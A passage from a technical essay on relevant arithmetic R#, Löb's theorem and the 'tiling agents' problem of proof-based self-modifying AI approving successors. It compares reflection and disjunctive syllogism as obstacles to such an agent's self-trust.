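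- If P holds, one use of P is already available, and P → (Q ∨ 0 < 0) follows.
- If P → 0 < 0 holds, then P → (Q ∨ 0 < 0) follows directly.

Either way, one use of P is enough. This adds "or 0 < 0", which does no harm in a proof meant to end in an absurdity.

This result also bears on Löb's theorem. In the part of the paper that dates from 1982, Slaney says it is an open question what form Gödel's theorems take without contraction, and he thinks Löb's theorem probably fails. Löb's argument uses contraction once, to get from □S → (□S → □A) to □S → □A. If we write □A as "the equation for A has a solution, or 0 < 0", this step has exactly the form that Slaney's method covers. Dropping contraction from the logic therefore does not block the step, and Löb's theorem could fail only if one of the argument's other conditions failed.

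## Could a self-trusting agent reason in R#?

Löb's theorem is a practical obstacle for a computer program that acts only on what it can prove and may have to approve its own replacement. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied such programs in a 2013 paper, announced in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. A "tiling" agent approves building very similar agents with similar goals, which can approve further agents in turn, like the repeating pattern on a tiled floor.

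### What a parent has to prove

Suppose that a parent agent takes an action only after proving, in a system S, that the action achieves its goal. It now has to decide whether to build a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same S. The parent cannot go through the successor's actions one by one, since the point of building it may be that it will be faster or better informed. It needs a general argument:

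1. If the successor takes an action, S proves that the action achieves the goal.
2. If S proves that an action achieves the goal, then the action achieves the goal.
3. So any action that the successor takes achieves the goal.

The parent can establish line 1 by examining the successor's program. Line 2 is reflection for S. If S is PA, then by Löb's theorem the parent can prove line 2 for a particular action only if PA already proves that the action achieves the goal, so the parent would have to do the successor's work in advance.

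A parent could still approve a successor that reasons in a weaker system. As *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* summarizes the 2013 result, an agent can trust only a reasoning system strictly weaker than its own, where "trust" means proving that the other agent's conclusions will be true. Each generation would then reason in a weaker system than the last. A single agent that has to rely on its own later reasoning faces the same difficulty.

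One comment on *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Nate Soares's guide to the paper, proposes that the parent check only that the successor acts on proofs in S and builds only agents under the same restriction. The commenter worries that such agents could never improve their logic. A more basic problem is that an agent using PA gets line 1 from this check but not line 2.

### Sums and halting programs

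R# does not prove line 2 in general, because it proves □A → A only when it proves A, given a suitable formula for □. But it does prove that every numerical equation provable in R# is true, which is enough for one kind of successor agent.

Imagine a successor that only displays equations, each after proving it in R#. It displays 27 × 37 = 999, which is correct. If it displayed 27 × 37 = 989, the two sides would differ by 10, and the three-hour clock shows that R# has no such proof. The parent can know this before the successor runs, because R# proves, for all k, m and n:

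**The successor does not display k × m = n, or k × m = n.**

The proof is essentially the same as the proof of reflection for equations, and it also covers any copy the successor makes of itself. The lighter requirement is therefore enough for these calculators. Each can prove in R# that the next one displays only correct equations, whereas PA, if consistent, cannot prove this about calculators that search for proofs in PA.

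The gain is modest, because checking a multiplication is easy. An agent that uses PA could get the same assurance by having its successor redo each calculation before displaying the result. The parent's assurance also fails once a successor may switch to a new program after proving in R# that the new program displays only correct equations. That claim is not an equation, and f (the sentence 0 ≠ 0) implies it. If PA were inconsistent, R# would prove the claim about every program, including faulty ones, so the parent cannot prove in general that such approvals are right.

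Now suppose the successor proves that a certain program halts with output 1. We can write this claim, like provability, as ∃x₁…∃xₖ(T = U). If it is true, R# can prove it by calculation. But the parent also wants to know that R# proves no false claims of this form, and the finitary guarantee does not cover this.

A clock excludes a false halting claim if the equation has no solution on that clock. Not every program that fails to halt has such a clock. If every one did, we could search for a solution among the natural numbers and, at the same time, for a clock without one. One of the two searches would always succeed, so we could decide whether any program halts with output 1. Alan Turing's 1936 work shows that no general method can do this.

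Other finitary methods also cannot show that R# never proves a false claim that a program halts. Consider a program that checks each number from 0 upwards and halts with output 1 if it finds one whose successor is 0. The claim that it halts amounts to E, the false sentence ∃x(x′ = 0). If PA were inconsistent, it would prove 0 = 1, and the conversion of PA proofs used for R♮ would give a proof of "0 = 1 or E" in R#. But 0 = 1 implies 0′ = 0, which implies E, so R# would prove E. A finitary proof that R# does not prove E would therefore show that PA is consistent.

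The parent could demand the numbers that solve T = U and check the halting claim by substituting them into the equation. For a long computation, however, those numbers encode the whole run, and a proof was attractive because nobody had to carry out the run.

### Proposals since 2013

Most later work has kept the agent's logic and changed what the agent must establish. Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, gives conditions under which some proof-based agents can tile, provided they can prove certain favorable facts about their environment. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, recall Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and sketch tiling results for agents that maximize expected utility. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces full certification of a successor with approximate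 trust over a limited period.

*Paraconsistent Tiling Agents (Very Early Draft)*, posted around 2015, does change the logic. It uses LP, the philosopher Graham Priest's "logic of paradox", which is paraconsistent, meaning that it lacks explosion. LP treats "not", "and" and "or" as the clocks do, with a middle value for sentences that are both true and false. According to the draft's author, an arithmetic based on LP proves reflection for all its sentences without proving everything. When asked which step of Löb's argument fails, the author could only guess.

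The draft relies on the T-schema, the principle that "A is true" is equivalent to A. In replies to comments, the author warns that if the conditional in this schema obeys contraction, Curry's paradox makes every sentence provable. The warning applies to R#, because the → of R obeys contraction. The author tentatively suggests that the conditional of RM3 would be safe, but contraction also holds in RM3, the three-valued logic of the clocks. Let C be a sentence equivalent to "if C is true, then 0 = 1". If C has the value +1 or 0, this implication has the value −1, and if C has the value −1, the implication has the value +1. The equivalence requires C and the implication to have the same value, so C can't have any of the three values.

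Another comment asks whether a proof that an action achieves the goal ever guarantees that it does. The concern is the procrastination paradox, in which an agent that must eventually press a button keeps postponing it because it can always prove that a later version of itself will press it. The commenter would like to identify a class of sentences that are true whenever the system proves them. Numerical equations are such a class for R#, and we can prove this by finitary means, so R# offers more on this point than the draft does.

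Active logic, described in *On the reasoning of real-world agents* (2005), also tightly limits what an agent may derive from a direct contradiction. Unlike R#, it keeps every classically sound rule, including disjunctive syllogism, for reasoning from consistent premises. Its designers were not trying to solve Löb's problem. No one appears to have proposed R# for tiling agents.

### Does the loss of disjunctive syllogism disqualify R#?

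One could reject R# for this purpose without mentioning reflection at all:

1. An agent needs disjunctive syllogism.
2. R# lacks disjunctive syllogism as a rule.
3. As a result, R# misses theorems of PA.
4. So R# is not good enough for an agent.

Everyday planning supports the claim that an agent needs disjunctive syllogism. Suppose an agent knows that its backup is on server A or server B, and then finds that the backup is not on server A. The agent seems bound to conclude that the backup is on server B. But the rules of relevant logic yield only that either the backup is on server B, or it both is and is not on server A.

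Even if γ were admissible in R#, the agent could not apply it to what it finds on a server. Admissibility concerns only theorems, and what the agent finds is an extra premise. An agent reasoning in R, where γ is admissible, would have the same problem. For everyday elimination of alternatives, Friedman's counterexample therefore matters less than the older result that γ is not derivable.

Within arithmetic the agent often has a substitute. Suppose that R# proves "A or B" and also proves "not-A". There are three common cases in which it can still reach B:

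- B is a sentence that f implies, such as the claim that a certain program never halts. The premises give "B or f", and hence B.
- A relevantly implies 0 = 1, and B contains no negation. Meyer proves that 0 = 1 implies every negation-free sentence, so A implies B.
- B is a true statement built from numerical equations without quantifiers, which R# can prove by calculation.

Whether the 0 = 1 case applies depends on how a programmer codes the information. Suppose a test outputs 0 for failure and 1 for success, and it outputs 0. The alternative "the test succeeded" then becomes 0 = 1, which the agent can eliminate. If the code for success were 2, the alternative would become 0 = 2, which does not imply every negation-free sentence. Designers could choose convenient codes, but it is odd for such an ordinary inference to depend on them.

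Meyer's more general solution is to allow disjunctive syllogism as a "practical inference" but ban it from strict derivations. A mathematician can keep the two separate, but a program that acts only on proofs has no informal way of reasoning, so any practical rule its designers add becomes part of what the parent has to trust. With γ added to R#, there is no longer a finitary proof that 0 = 1 is unprovable.

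R# certainly misses theorems of PA, but the effect on an agent depends on the kind of claim:

| Claim about a program | What R# proves |
|---|---|
| It halts with output 1 on this input. | Every true claim |
| It never halts on this input. | Every claim that PA proves |
| It halts on every input. | Every claim that PA proves, with "or f" added |

The table applies if we write these claims with polynomial equations. R# may also prove the last row's claim without "or f", but nothing guarantees this. The quadratic residue formula has a more complicated form than any of the three claims. Quadratic residues matter in cryptography, but a program works with particular numbers, for which R# can calculate the a and b that the formula requires. It is hard to think of a program whose approval would depend on the general formula in its positive form.

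A critic can answer that nobody has a complete list of the theorems R# misses. An agent could not reuse a textbook PA proof without checking each step for relevance. PA may also have a short proof that a very long computation halts, while the only obvious proof in R# follows the computation step by step. These are real drawbacks, but they do not show that R# is unusable. PA also cannot prove some true claims, including that certain programs never halt, so missing theorems alone cannot disqualify a system.

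### Contradictions and negative beliefs

If PA contained a contradiction, it would prove that every action achieves the agent's goal. R# should limit the damage. Meyer, crediting the logician Nuel Belnap, compares a contradiction in ordinary reasoning to "a flea bite", since we isolate it and carry on. He holds that it becomes "a whale bite" only if everything follows from it. An R# agent is protected from this when its goal is a numerical equation, because even a contradictory R# would not prove a false equation.

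The protection fails for many safety requirements, because they are negative. For example, "This program never deletes the log" means that a certain equation has no solution, and f implies every claim of that form. If R# contained a contradiction, it would therefore prove that every program meets every safety requirement of this form, though it would not license every action.

Designers could instead state the requirement positively, by listing the permitted commands and asking for a proof that the program issues only commands on the list. Such a claim, written without negation, need not follow from f, and some clock may exclude it when it is false. But the proof may then need disjunctive syllogism to rule out the other commands, so the agent would be better protected but would approve fewer programs.

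An agent might also try to check that its plan is free of conflict. A comment on *Paraconsistent Tiling Agents* considers letting an agent take action a only if it proves both a → G and ¬(a → ¬G), where G is the goal. The commenter doubts that this will work, because it is hard to express "consistently" in a paraconsistent logic. The doubt applies to R# as well, since a proof of ¬(a → ¬G) does not rule out a proof of a → ¬G. A program could search for proofs of both formulas and refuse to act if it found them, but it would catch only the conflicts it found before the search ended.

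### Reading "A or f" as A

An agent whose designers are sure that arithmetic is consistent might act on A whenever R# proves "A or f". This policy would recover all of PA, including the quadratic residue formula.

But this policy also restores the risk that R# was meant to limit. If R# contained a contradiction, it would prove f, and therefore "A or f" for every A. The agent would then accept every sentence, just as if it had reasoned classically. It would accept even false sums such as "2 + 2 = 5", because the clocks do not rule out a proof of "2 + 2 = 5 or f".

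As a compromise, the agent could demand a proof of A itself when A is a numerical equation and drop "or f" only from other sentences. The agent loses nothing by this, since R# settles numerical equations by calculation, and its arithmetic would not depend on the consistency of PA. Its other conclusions, including halting claims and safety requirements, still would.

This dependence brings back the original problem, because a successor that drops "or f" in effect reasons in PA. To approve it in general, the parent needs reflection for PA. A similar dispute appears in the comments on *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*. One commenter objects that adding to a logic L the belief that L is sound gives a larger logic that still cannot prove its own soundness. The reply is that the parent only needs to trust the successor's proofs in L, whatever the successor believes about L. This works for equations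 proved in R#, which the clocks guarantee regardless of the successor's beliefs, but not for "A or f", because the successor drops f to reach its conclusions.

### Which obstacle is deeper?

For the problem that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff posed, the lack of reflection seems to be a deeper obstacle than the lack of disjunctive syllogism. Adding disjunctive syllogism to R# would give the agent all the theorems of PA, and the agent would then face Löb's theorem in its usual form. Löb's argument for → does not use disjunctive syllogism. The missing rule also does not prevent the parent from stating its approval, which requires sentences such as "the successor does not take this action, or the goal holds". When these sentences are written with polynomial equations, f implies the first half, so R# proves them whenever PA does.

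The case for the opposite answer is that neither R# nor PA has general reflection, but only R# has the defect of losing classical reasoning. That loss matters more if designers avoid Löb's theorem by some other route. Ordinary probability theory, for instance, has elimination of alternatives built in. The probability of "A or B" is at most the sum of the probabilities of A and B, so if "A or B" is certain and A has probability 0, then B is certain. An agent that reasons this way already accepts the inference that R# rejects, so it would have little reason to do its arithmetic in R#.

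The two obstacles are also connected. If PA is consistent, adding disjunctive syllogism to R# would leave it unable to prove even that 0 = 1 is not one of its theorems. An agent that added this rule to recover its classical reasoning would therefore lose the small amount of self-trust that R# provides.
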